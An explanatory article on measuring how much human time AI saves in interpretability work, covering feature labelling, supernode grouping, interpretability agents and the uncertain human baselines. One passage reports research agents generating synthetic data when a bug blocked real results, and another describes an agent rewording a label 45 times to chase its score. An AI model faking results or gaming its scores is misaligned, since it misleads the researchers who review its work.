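# How much time AI saves in interpretability research, and how much human checking it requires

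## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up interpretability research?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. A language model contains a very large number of simple numerical units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Anyone with access to the model can read every neuron's value for any text, but the values mean little to people because one concept is usually spread over many neurons and one neuron usually takes part in many concepts. Researchers therefore look for units that people can understand and work out how those units combine to produce the model's answers. Much of this work is slow and manual, and researchers have begun to hand parts of it to other language models. Claims that AI speeds up the field are about this handover, but they can mean quite different things.

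### What interpretability researchers study

A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that becomes active for a recognisable pattern in the text. In 2024 Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active when the model read about the bridge in English, Japanese or Russian, or processed an image of it. When the researchers amplified the feature and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This is evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, since a feature could be active for a topic without having any such effect.

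Researchers find features using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to split a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One SAE had about 131,000 features, fewer than 60 of which were active at any one point in a text.

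A circuit is the set of model components that together produce one behaviour. The usual textbook example is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the published circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The circuit has 18 attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another), which human researchers sorted into six groups by function.

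An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small model the name of a fictional body, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by a bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, arrows run from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the right initial letters, to the output. Real graphs are much messier than this, and often keep hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows even after software has removed the less influential parts.

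A supernode is a group of features in an attribution graph that a reader treats as one concept. On the acronym prompt, three features were active on the word "Digital", each for different cases and contexts of the word. The acronym depended only on the word starting with a D, so the researchers merged the three. Merging them might be a mistake on a prompt where capital letters matter. The right grouping depends on the prompt and on what the researcher wants to explain.

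### The jobs that researchers give to AI

Labelling comes first, because features don't come with names. In Paulo and colleagues' procedure, software runs the model over ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) and records where each feature becomes active. A language model then reads 40 short passages per feature, with the active words marked, and writes a feature label, a short description of what makes the feature active or what it does to the output. One feature was active in passages about retreating, returning and circling back, and its label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement. Using only the label, a second language model then tries to pick out the texts that activate the feature, and its success rate is the detection score.

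Grouping means sorting the features of an attribution graph into supernodes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier approaches as fully manual, but there are now several automatic ones. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) sorts features by how they respond to a small set of test prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives the feature descriptions to a language model, which names the groups and fills them in several passes. One of its prompts is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model being studied completes with "Austin". A reader hopes to see a supernode for Texas, the intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

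The most ambitious job to give AI is a whole investigation. An interpretability agent is a language model that uses tools to design and run interpretability experiments itself. In Haklay and colleagues' system, a person chooses the task and the circuit, and the agent studies the circuit's components one at a time. In each round, it reads the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses, and picks the next experiments. It continues until it settles on a description of what the component does, which took 4.5 rounds per component on average. *You and Your Research Agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes staff giving an agent much looser instructions. They asked it to find interesting features in a model of DNA sequences, with little more guidance than some example code and a dataset.

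### Counting the human hours

All of this still takes people's time, though the time goes to different activities. Speedup, as the word should be understood from here on, is the human time a task takes without AI divided by the human time it takes with AI, for results of equal quality. The time with AI is a sum:

speedup = hours without AI ÷ (briefing + supervising + reviewing + rework)

Briefing is the time a researcher spends telling the AI what to do and giving it the background it needs. This can take a long time in research because, as the Goodfire team points out, much of that background is in old chat threads or in a researcher's memory of ideas that already failed. Supervising is the time spent watching the work, answering questions and stopping the agent when it goes wrong.

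The review burden is the human time spent checking AI output before relying on it, and rework is the human time spent correcting or redoing output that fails the check. For example, the same team's agents sometimes generated synthetic data when a bug blocked the final results. Noticing this is review, while fixing the bug and running the experiment properly is rework. The team regards human verification as the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents, which suggests that the review burden is the main thing to track for investigations. It also means that AI saves time only when the output that passes saves more time than it takes to check all the output.

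The condition of equal quality is hard to meet. A researcher who stops checking raises the ratio, because the denominator shrinks while the errors stay in the results. Even people who do check tend to produce something different when they have AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment that randomly assigned whether open-source programmers could use AI on each task. Some of the programmers said that the finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Programmers can at least run the code to see whether it works, but there is no such test for supernodes. *ADAG* notes that, because people had always done the grouping by hand, it was unclear in advance what properties a good supernode has. Without a way to tell whether two groupings are equally good, we can't say exactly how much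 faster one of them was to make.

### Four quantities that people confuse

People report four quantities as speed: human hours, elapsed time (from the start of a task to its end, including nights and waiting), computing cost, and the number of outputs.

An invented case shows how much these measures can differ. A researcher wants to explain how a model handles a certain kind of question, and needs twenty experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Each experiment takes an hour on a machine that costs $5 an hour. Because she has other duties, she spends only half an hour a day on the project, reading the last result and setting up the next experiment. Later she does a project of the same size with an agent. On Monday she spends two hours briefing the agent and one hour supervising it. The agent reads each result as it arrives and starts the next experiment immediately,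 so all twenty finish overnight. On Tuesday she spends five hours reviewing the results and two hours redoing an analysis that the agent got wrong. The agent has also run forty side experiments that she didn't ask for and doesn't read, and the language model behind it costs another $100.

| Quantity | By hand | With the agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 20 working days | 2 working days | 10 times faster |
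| Human hours | 10 | 10 | no faster |
| Computing cost | $100 | $400 | 4 times as expensive |
| Outputs | 20 experiments | 60 experiments | 3 times as many |

She could truthfully report a tenfold acceleration or a threefold rise in output, even though her speedup, as defined above, would be exactly one. If she had skipped Tuesday's review, her speedup would have been more than three, but the faulty analysis would still be in her results. Finishing sooner is a benefit, particularly if somebody is waiting for the answer, but it has not freed any of her time for a second project.

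Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features at $200, and Patel and colleagues put the cost of grouping one attribution graph at roughly $0.05 to $0.60, depending on its size. Both are computing costs. A full annotation by hand can take one to two researcher-hours, but the second figure is not the price of saving that time, because it leaves out the time a researcher needs to decide whether to trust the grouping.

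Elapsed time also gets mistaken for human time, and agents have made this mistake easier to make. Some programmers in the METR experiment found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. Timing the task from start to finish would count the whole wait as human time. One alternative is to count only the time when a person is visibly active. In an analysis of coding sessions by seven of its own staff, METR (2026) added up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agents were running. This avoids counting the wait, but it can also miss a good part of the review burden, because someone who reads an agent's results for half an hour without typing adds almost nothing to the total.

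### Hours that nobody would have spent

The numerator, "hours without AI", is also hard to interpret, because often nobody would have done the task without AI.

A note on task substitution by METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of the engineer's day lies between the two. These speedups are close because AI only halves the time for one task. If AI instead cut the time for a pull request from five hours to one, and the engineer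 still split the day evenly between the two tasks, the speedups would be 1.67 for the old day's work and 3 for the new.

The cost of some interpretability tasks has fallen much further than that. If a person could write a decent feature label in five minutes, a million labels would take about 83,000 hours, or some forty working years. The computing for AI to write them costs $200. No laboratory would have assigned a person to the job for forty years, and Paulo and colleagues call labelling at this scale infeasible for humans. AI therefore extends what researchers can do here, rather than saving them 83,000 hours.

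Patel and colleagues give an example of each kind. When their method groups the features of a graph that a researcher already wanted to understand, it saves one or two hours of human work, minus the time spent checking. They also ran it on 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, had another language model rate how interesting the results were, and read the top ten themselves, of which two were interesting. The grouping alone would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours by hand, but no one would have done it. So the sensible question is whether two interesting graphs were worth the hours people spent setting up the run and reading ten graphs.

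Work of this second kind is a good share of what people do with AI in neighbouring jobs. In a survey by Anthropic (2025), 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a similar warning about its estimates for the programmers of OpenAI's Codex. Without AI they would have built less, or built differently, so the estimated time saved is an upper bound. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the gain in value ran from 1.4 to 2 times. These are people's impressions, and METR doubts the gains are that large, but one would expect speed to rise more than value if AI draws people towards tasks it has made quicker.

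A single batch of AI output can both replace human work and extend it. Suppose a researcher studies one attribution graph with eighty features, which she would otherwise have had to read and name herself. If she takes the names from a batch of a million automatic labels, she saves only the time needed to name those eighty, minus the time she spends checking and correcting the labels. Checking and correcting may take significant time. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels when they annotated their graphs, and generally found human labels more reliable.

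## How long does interpretability take by hand?

The usual estimate for reading an attribution graph by hand is one to two hours, but there is no usual estimate for finding a circuit. The steps involved are much better documented than the time they take.

### Finding a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a good case to follow because it describes nearly every step of finding a circuit, the one that makes GPT-2 Small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers chose this task partly because a person can see how to solve it. One finds all the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and answers with the one that is left. They generated test sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. A language model scores every possible next word, so they measured success by how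 far the right name's score exceeded the wrong name's. The margin averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

The researchers next looked for the attention heads that mattered among GPT-2 Small's 144. They ran the model on a test sentence but replaced one head's output, along one chosen route through the network, with the output it gives when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the margin falls, that route was carrying information about the names that the model needed. They used this method, which they call path patching, to work backwards from the answer. Patching each head's direct route to the output identified three heads that pushed strongly towards the right name and two that pushed against it.

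To learn what the three helpful heads did, the researchers looked at which words the heads attended to, and found that it was mostly "Mary". They guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and tested the guess in two ways. First, they checked on 500 sentences whether a head raised a name's score more when it attended to that name more, and found a correlation above 0.81. Second, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

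After explaining one class of heads, the researchers asked why these heads attend to Mary and not to John. They patched the routes leading into them and found four more heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. These four depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Every round followed the same steps (locate, look, guess, test), but each guess needed its own test. For example, the researchers suspected that the four steering heads used two separate signals, one for which name occurs twice and one for where it first occurs, so they had to design altered inputs that kept one signal and reversed the other. Software can locate the heads by trying each one in turn, but someone has to think up the guess and a test that could prove it wrong.

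Then they checked whether they had missed anything. They switched off all the name-copying heads at once, expecting the circuit to fail, and the margin fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers picked the eight strongest of these backups. Four closely resembled the original copiers, and the other four behaved in three different ways. With the backups the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. (The version that Haklay and colleagues gave their agent has 18 heads in six groups, which is what remains without the backups.)

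It's hard to say when this work was finished. The model kept 87% of its margin with every head outside the circuit switched off. In a harder test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared their margins. When a search procedure chose the heads, the margins differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original margin of 3.56. The explanation was good but incomplete, and another team might have stopped earlier or continued for months.

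Wang and colleagues, five people all affiliated with Redwood Research, don't state in the main text how long the project took. They mention time only to explain why they left out some checks on the heads that detect repetition. Even a precise total would be hard to use as a baseline, because it would include the time spent developing path patching, the method they invented for this project. A second team that already had the method would presumably need fewer hours for the same model. It is less clear how much of the work carries over to another model. In a first look at GPT-2 Medium, the researchers again found a small set of heads that directly influence the output, but some of these heads didn't attend to the names at all.

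### Reading an attribution graph

Before anyone can draw an attribution graph, someone has to train a network whose features stand in for part of the model. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Training one takes considerable cost and effort, but the same transcoder can be used for every later graph, and the times people quote per graph seem to leave out this training.

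The researcher first chooses how many of the less influential nodes (mostly features) to prune, which determines how much there is to read. For one acronym prompt, the default setting of Ameisen and colleagues left 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70. Completeness measures how much of the influence in the graph comes from the remaining nodes rather than from unexplained parts. A looser setting raised completeness to 0.87 but left 236 nodes.

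Next, the researcher looks at passages of text in which each feature is active and at the words it makes more or less likely. Features in the early layers often respond to one particular word, and features in the late layers often promote one, so these are quick to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the researcher may also have to look at which other features they connect to. Some features need a judgement call. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues kept a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group although it is more active on the word "synergy", because it also responds to the name, which was what mattered for this prompt.

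The researchers had no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. They sometimes grouped features that were active in similar contexts, and sometimes features that had similar effects on the output or similar connections. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. In 2025 they tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce the full range of groupings they needed.

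Finally, the researcher tests the groups on the real model, since the graph describes only the stand-in. They suppress all the features in one group and check whether the other groups and the model's answer change as the graph predicts.

### The Dallas example

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the result. It examines a graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The researchers formed groups for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", among others. One path in the graph runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". This supports the view that the model first works out the state and then its capital, though the researchers also found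 a shortcut alongside these two steps.

The researchers fixed the labels and groups before running any tests, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model answered with something that wasn't a capital.

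The most persuasive test replaced the model's Texas features with California features, after which the model answered "Sacramento". Finding the California features required making a second graph, for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and repeating the whole analysis on it. Getting this kind of evidence for one prompt therefore requires reading at least two graphs.

There is also a hand-annotated graph of the Dallas prompt for the small model Gemma 2 2B, and the size of that graph is on record. Birardi and Paulo report that it has 1,182 features at the cut-off they chose. The human annotation pins 21 of them, fewer than 2%, in five named supernodes. Only 30% of the influence that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer passes through those 21 features. (Their own automatic grouping uses several hundred features, so the two are not the same product.)

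At one minute per feature, reading all 1,182 features would take a person almost twenty hours. An estimate of one or two hours can be right only if the reader studies a small part of the graph, which appears to be normal practice. In the 15 human-annotated graphs for the same model that Patel and colleagues examined, the annotators had grouped an average of 33.7 features per graph, in 6.6 groups. One to two hours per graph works out to about two to four minutes per grouped feature, including the time spent on features that the reader looked at and discarded.

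The size of the whole graph also depends on who prepared it. For the same Dallas prompt and the same Gemma model, Patel and colleagues worked from a graph of 42 features, because they used a different kind of transcoder and pruned much more heavily. Reading all 42 at a minute each would take less than an hour. "Hours per graph" is therefore an imprecise measure even when the prompt and the model stay the same.

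### Where the one-to-two-hour figure comes from

The figure circulates in at least three versions. Patel and colleagues write that fully annotating an attribution graph "can take one to two researcher-hours", and Birardi and Paulo write that an experienced circuit tracer has been reported to need "on the order of two hours per prompt". Both papers cite "Lindsey et al., 2025b", but the label refers to a different work in each. Patel and colleagues cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, while Birardi and Paulo cite a video panel with Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen, Tom McGrath and Neel Nanda. The panel is the first part of a two-part series that Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and graphs, lists as "Attribution Graphs for Dummies".

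*On the Biology* describes the manual work in its overview of the method and its Dallas example. Neither passage gives a figure in hours, though Lindsey and colleagues remark there that their interface for reading graphs is fairly complex and takes time to master. Anthropic said in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the announcement it published with the paper on 27 March 2025, that understanding the circuits takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words.

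The three versions differ in how they describe the task and the worker, as well as in the number. Annotating a graph could mean labelling and grouping its features without any tests, whereas understanding a circuit might well include the tests. Only the panel's version specifies who does the work, and it assumes an experienced person. Anthropic was presumably thinking of its own staff, who had built the tools.

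None of these writers describes anyone timing the work. Anthropic gives a general impression without explaining how it arrived at it. The panel's figure most likely comes from practitioners' memories of their own work, and Patel and colleagues pass on an estimate that they attribute to others. Estimates from memory or impression can still be roughly right, particularly from people who have read a lot of graphs, but they provide little information about how much the time varies between easy and hard prompts or between readers.

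| Work by hand | Stated time | Who gives it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and testing the 26-head circuit | None in the main text | Wang and colleagues | No figure to classify |
| Understanding the circuits on a short prompt | A few hours | Anthropic | Estimated |
| Reading the graph for one prompt, experienced reader | About two hours | Birardi and Paulo, from a video panel | Probably remembered |
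| Fully annotating one graph | One to two hours | Patel and colleagues, citing Lindsey and colleagues | Estimated, second-hand |

Neither estimate of the time it takes to label a feature by hand is a measurement. The earlier rate of five minutes per label is an assumption made to show the scale, and someone labelling only features tied to one obvious word would surely be faster. The two to four minutes per grouped feature in the annotated graphs comes from dividing an untimed estimate by a count. The two figures are at least of the same order of magnitude, and they are too rough to expect closer agreement.

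### How much weight the baseline can bear

The published graphs are the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the other graphs took as long to read, one to two hours per graph becomes four to eight hours per useful graph. The true figure is probably lower, because an experienced reader can give up early on an unpromising graph, but no one has recorded how early. The failures matter for estimating how much time AI saves per finding, but not how much it saves on a single graph.

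The Dallas prompt is also unusually easy to analyze. It has a known answer and an obvious intermediate step, and whoever annotated the Gemma graph could probably look up what Anthropic's researchers had found in Haiku. Confirming an expected pattern in a graph should take less time than reading one without knowing what to look for. In the poetry example in *On the Biology*, Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise its rhymes but found that it planned them, so they had to drop their first explanation and test another.

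This uncertainty about how long the work takes by hand makes the speedup uncertain too. Suppose an AI groups the features of a graph, and a researcher spends only half an hour on the task, checking the result. The speedup is 2 if grouping by hand takes one hour, 4 if it takes two, and 6 if "a few hours" means three. An uncertain baseline matters less when the saving is enormous, as it is for a million feature labels, but here it can determine whether the gain is modest or large.

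## How much work does AI save in labelling features?

Labelling has a more settled procedure than the other jobs that interpretability researchers give to AI, and several teams have published figures for each step. These figures are in dollars, tokens and scores, and rarely in human hours. To judge from them whether AI saves work, readers need to know what the scores measure.

### From texts to a scored label

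Whether a feature gets a label depends partly on the choice of text, because the pipeline starts by collecting texts that activate each feature. When Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens through Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer of the larger SAE were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active.

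The label the language model writes depends on which 40 passages it reads. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activity led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, which had a detection score of 0.74. Passages from the feature's whole range of activity led to a wider label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the passages with the strongest activity gave the better label. It was clear and scored 0.89, while passages from the whole range produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

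The last step is scoring the label. In detection, the scoring model uses the label to judge whether each passage activates the feature. Half of the passages don't, so a label picked at random scores about 0.5. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are highlighted, and the model judges whether those words activate the feature. The two scores can differ. One label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing because a highlighted "is" is easy to recognise as such a verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection because so many passages contain one, whether or not they activate the feature.

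The median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, so a typical label lets the model sort about three passages in four correctly. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 of the labels fitted the passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, where 1 would mean that the ratings and scores ranked the labels identically. The scores are a fair guide to human opinion on average, but they often differ from it on a particular label.

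The approach goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, then predicted from the label how active the neuron would be at each word. Each label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. OpenAI said the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8. GPT-4's labels were also worse than those written by people.

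Two years later, Paulo and colleagues compared human labels for 100 features with labels by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Both sets had a median detection score of 0.74. On the older score that uses predicted activity, the human labels still did better, with 0.36 against 0.29.

### What labels and scores cost

EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Much of the difference comes from scoring, because the earlier methods predicted activity word by word, which takes far more tokens than answering yes or no.

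Scoring labels still costs more than writing them. The $200 that Paulo and colleagues quote for a million labels covers only writing them. Scoring them by both detection and fuzzing, with 100 passages for each, would add about $12,600 with a model of the same size, roughly sixty times as much. In a smaller project, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), scoring accounted for $45 of the roughly $50 spent on 540 features.

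*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Judging all 2,048 features of one SAE would cost roughly $420, or 20 cents each. Judging only the features that recur in independently trained SAEs would cut this to $43, but it requires training extra SAEs. In a trial on 141 features, filtering also produced only about half as many finds.

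*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write a label directly from a feature's direction inside the model, without collecting texts. Its best version agreed with the existing Neuronpedia label 52% of the time on a broad test set, and 27% of the time for a late layer of the same model. Even agreement wouldn't prove a label right, because the existing labels are themselves inferred from passages that activate the feature.

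For the few features that a researcher would otherwise have read herself, these costs matter less than whether she can rely on the label.

### What a person finds on checking the labels

In the Fall 2025 cohort of SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), Parkhamchuk and Payne used Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, to label the first 50 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They then checked the labels by hand. To pass, a label had to account for most of the feature's activity, take no more than a sentence or two, hold up on edge cases, have a clear boundary, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

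Nineteen of the 50 labels failed. Seven didn't match the feature's actual pattern closely enough, typically because they were too narrow or too broad. Another seven described the texts in which a feature is active, although the feature appeared to be about what the model will write next. Two were wrong, including one that described a feature as detecting short pieces of words when it detects tokens ending in "u". The remaining three were unclear or too long, such as an 89-word list of weekdays and time ranges for which 14 words were enough.

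Nineteen out of 50 is 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 52%. That interval accounts only for the small number of features. The rate elsewhere could well fall outside it, because all 50 features came from one layer of one small model and were the first 50 in the SAE's numbering, not a random sample. The relevant rate also depends on how the labels are used. Someone browsing a list for features about television can tolerate a long-winded label, and only two of the 50 labels were flatly wrong. Someone who wants to amplify a feature to change the model's behaviour needs to know how the feature affects the output, which seven labels left out.

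Labels that leave out a feature's effect on the output may be a bigger problem than seven in 50 suggests. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called DAFI that separately describes what activates a feature and what it promotes in the output. In their example, a feature is active on words about cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". The two descriptions differed for 71% of the features where DAFI had reliable versions of both, so a label that mentions only the activating texts would leave out what most of those features promote.

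Low scores only roughly identify bad labels, so a researcher who saves time by checking only the low-scoring labels may miss some bad ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether new passages, written to match a feature's pattern, activate that feature. Eight features had label scores above 0.9, but their new passages never activated them. In three of these cases, the passages may be at fault. Other features had label scores of 0.6 or lower but still looked easy for a person to interpret.

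### Experts against the pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix the faults they had found. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and could read passages from a feature's whole range of activity, write sentences to test a guess, and amplify the feature to see what changed. They also asked expert interpretability researchers to write labels using Neuronpedia and the same kinds of test. The comparison covers 27 features and adds a third score, embedding, which uses a small model to measure how close each passage is in meaning to the label.

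| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Standard pipeline (Delphi) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |

The summary compares the experts' detection score (58%) with average scores for the agent (82%) and Delphi (84%). When the same measures are compared, the experts' average score was 16 points below Delphi's. They were 27 points behind Delphi on detection and less than two points behind on embedding.

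People with better tools and more care probably didn't understand the features less well, and the individual labels suggest another explanation for their lower scores. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", and its detection score was 97.5%. The expert's label scored 59%, though it also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified on which word of each phrase the feature is active. For another feature, the expert wrote that it predicts a next word related to applications, and scored 55%, while Delphi described the input texts and scored 85.5%. Including the feature's effect on the next word seems to have lowered the expert's score by about thirty points, although leaving out an effect of this kind counted as a fault in the check of 50 labels.

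The experts had written their labels to meet the five criteria, so they considered more than the strongest activity, which tends to follow a clear pattern. The weaker activity makes up more than 98% of the total and is much noisier, so labels that cover it need qualifications. The scoring model has to turn the whole label into a yes or no for each passage, and it can misapply a qualified label more easily than a short, rough one. One expert label scored about 30% on detection, worse than guessing, although it was accurate when tested by hand.

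Other factors may explain part of the gap. Haiku 4.5 did all the scoring, and Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scoring models give lower scores to the same labels, so a stronger model might handle qualifications better. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the expert labels better, but they chose the criteria, and the experts were trying to meet them. They describe no comparison in which judges rated the labels without knowing who wrote them. Some of the expert labels may have been too complicated to be useful.

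Human labels also vary a lot. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that people don't always write labels with detection and fuzzing in mind. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that people had labelled for an earlier project. The labels average about three words, only 235 of them are distinct, and 101 features have the label "plural nouns". It should be easy for a model to match a label like that, and much harder to match one from an expert who spends time testing edge cases. A claim that AI matches human labels therefore means little unless we know what kind of human labels were used.

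A careful label can score 59% and a cruder one 97.5%, which is a serious problem for any claim that AI matches experts at lower cost. Equal or higher scores for the AI don't show that its labels are as good as the experts'. A speedup requires results of equal quality, so these scores can't establish one, however cheap the labels are. The scores also don't show that the cheap labels are bad. For someone skimming thousands of features, "the phrase 'so far'" may well be the more useful description.

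Ratings by people who don't know where a label came from would be a better test. Liu and colleagues did part of this by having two researchers with SAE experience rate DAFI's descriptions of how 40 features link input to output, without seeing the automatic scores. The researchers' verdicts matched the automatic pass or fail in 95% and 92.5% of cases, which suggests that a model judge can replace an expert on this question. But they rated only machine-written descriptions, so the results don't show how these compare with descriptions written by an expert.

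### What further passes gain, and what they cost

If one pass fails on more than a third of features, the obvious remedy is to have the AI test and revise its label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built InterpAgent to do this. In each round, it writes sentences that should activate the feature if the label is right, along with similar sentences that shouldn't, and runs them through the model. It scores the label on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, and revises it where it scored worst. After up to four rounds, it ranks the original label and all the revisions. A revised label ranked first for 64% of 1,600 features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet.

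These win rates are less impressive than they look, because there are up to four revised labels for each original. If all five were equally good and luck decided the ranking, a revised label would come first 80% of the time, which is about what happened with Gemini and Claude. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first 37% of the time, well above the 20% expected from luck. Choosing the best of five labels is probably still better than taking the first one, but the figures don't show that testing and revising contributed much. Similarly, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and their agent.

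The individual cases are more persuasive. One of InterpAgent's original labels described a feature as about knowledge and understanding of technology. The revisions added that the feature responds to informal French in such discussions. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent corrected a label that attributed a feature's activity to the word "on", when the feature responds to nouns related to television.

Other teams also report average gains. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* gives a 7.7% improvement in prediction accuracy on features that are hard to interpret. DAFI's revisions raised its score for describing what activates a feature from 82.1 to 91.4, on a test that includes near misses that should not activate the feature. However, DAFI revises its descriptions using the same scores that Liu and colleagues then use to evaluate them, and an agent can raise a score without learning anything new about the feature.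 In one run, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tested four theories and then reworded its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement. The agent also rarely used its tool for amplifying features to see their effect on the output, because what it learned that way didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores.

InterpAgent makes 13 calls to a language model per feature instead of one, takes 176 seconds instead of 7.4, and costs 34 times as much. With GPT-4o mini, that is still only 0.6 cents per feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Labelling all 16,384 features in the SAE they used, which covers only one of the model's 26 layers, would cost between about $6,400 and $27,900.

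| Method | Computing cost per feature | For 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, label only (Paulo and colleagues) | $0.0002 | $3 |
| One pass, with detection and fuzzing scores (Paulo and colleagues) | $0.013 | $210 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $100 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-5.4 (estimate) | $0.12 | $2,000 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | $0.39 to $1.70 | $6,400 to $27,900 |

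At five minutes per label, the rough rate assumed earlier, a person would need about 1,370 hours to label this SAE. The agent costs $5 to $20 for each hour of human labelling it replaces, which is cheap compared with a researcher's time, though each hour she spends checking the labels reduces the saving. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, however, Delphi could label and score the whole SAE for about $210, and it scored two points higher than the agent on the 27 features. The agent costs 30 to 130 times as much, so the case for using it has to rest on qualities that the scores don't measure. Parkhamchuk and Payne find the agent's labels shorter and more readable, and better when they are right.

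Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also make one of the few claims about human time saved. They ran InterpAgent's feature search on a small model trained on Python code, in which other researchers had already traced circuits by hand. The search found two of the four neurons that the manual analysis had identified as responsible for closing quotation marks. They report that this cut the analysis from about one researcher-day to under two minutes.

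Taken at face value, that is a more than 200-fold speedup, but the two minutes cover only the system's running time and leave out the human work of deciding what to look for. The researchers had set up 16 categories of Python code, including separate ones for single and double quotation marks. The search also recovered only half of the neurons, and the earlier day of manual work showed which of its results were right. In a model that nobody had analysed before, a researcher would have had to work that out herself.

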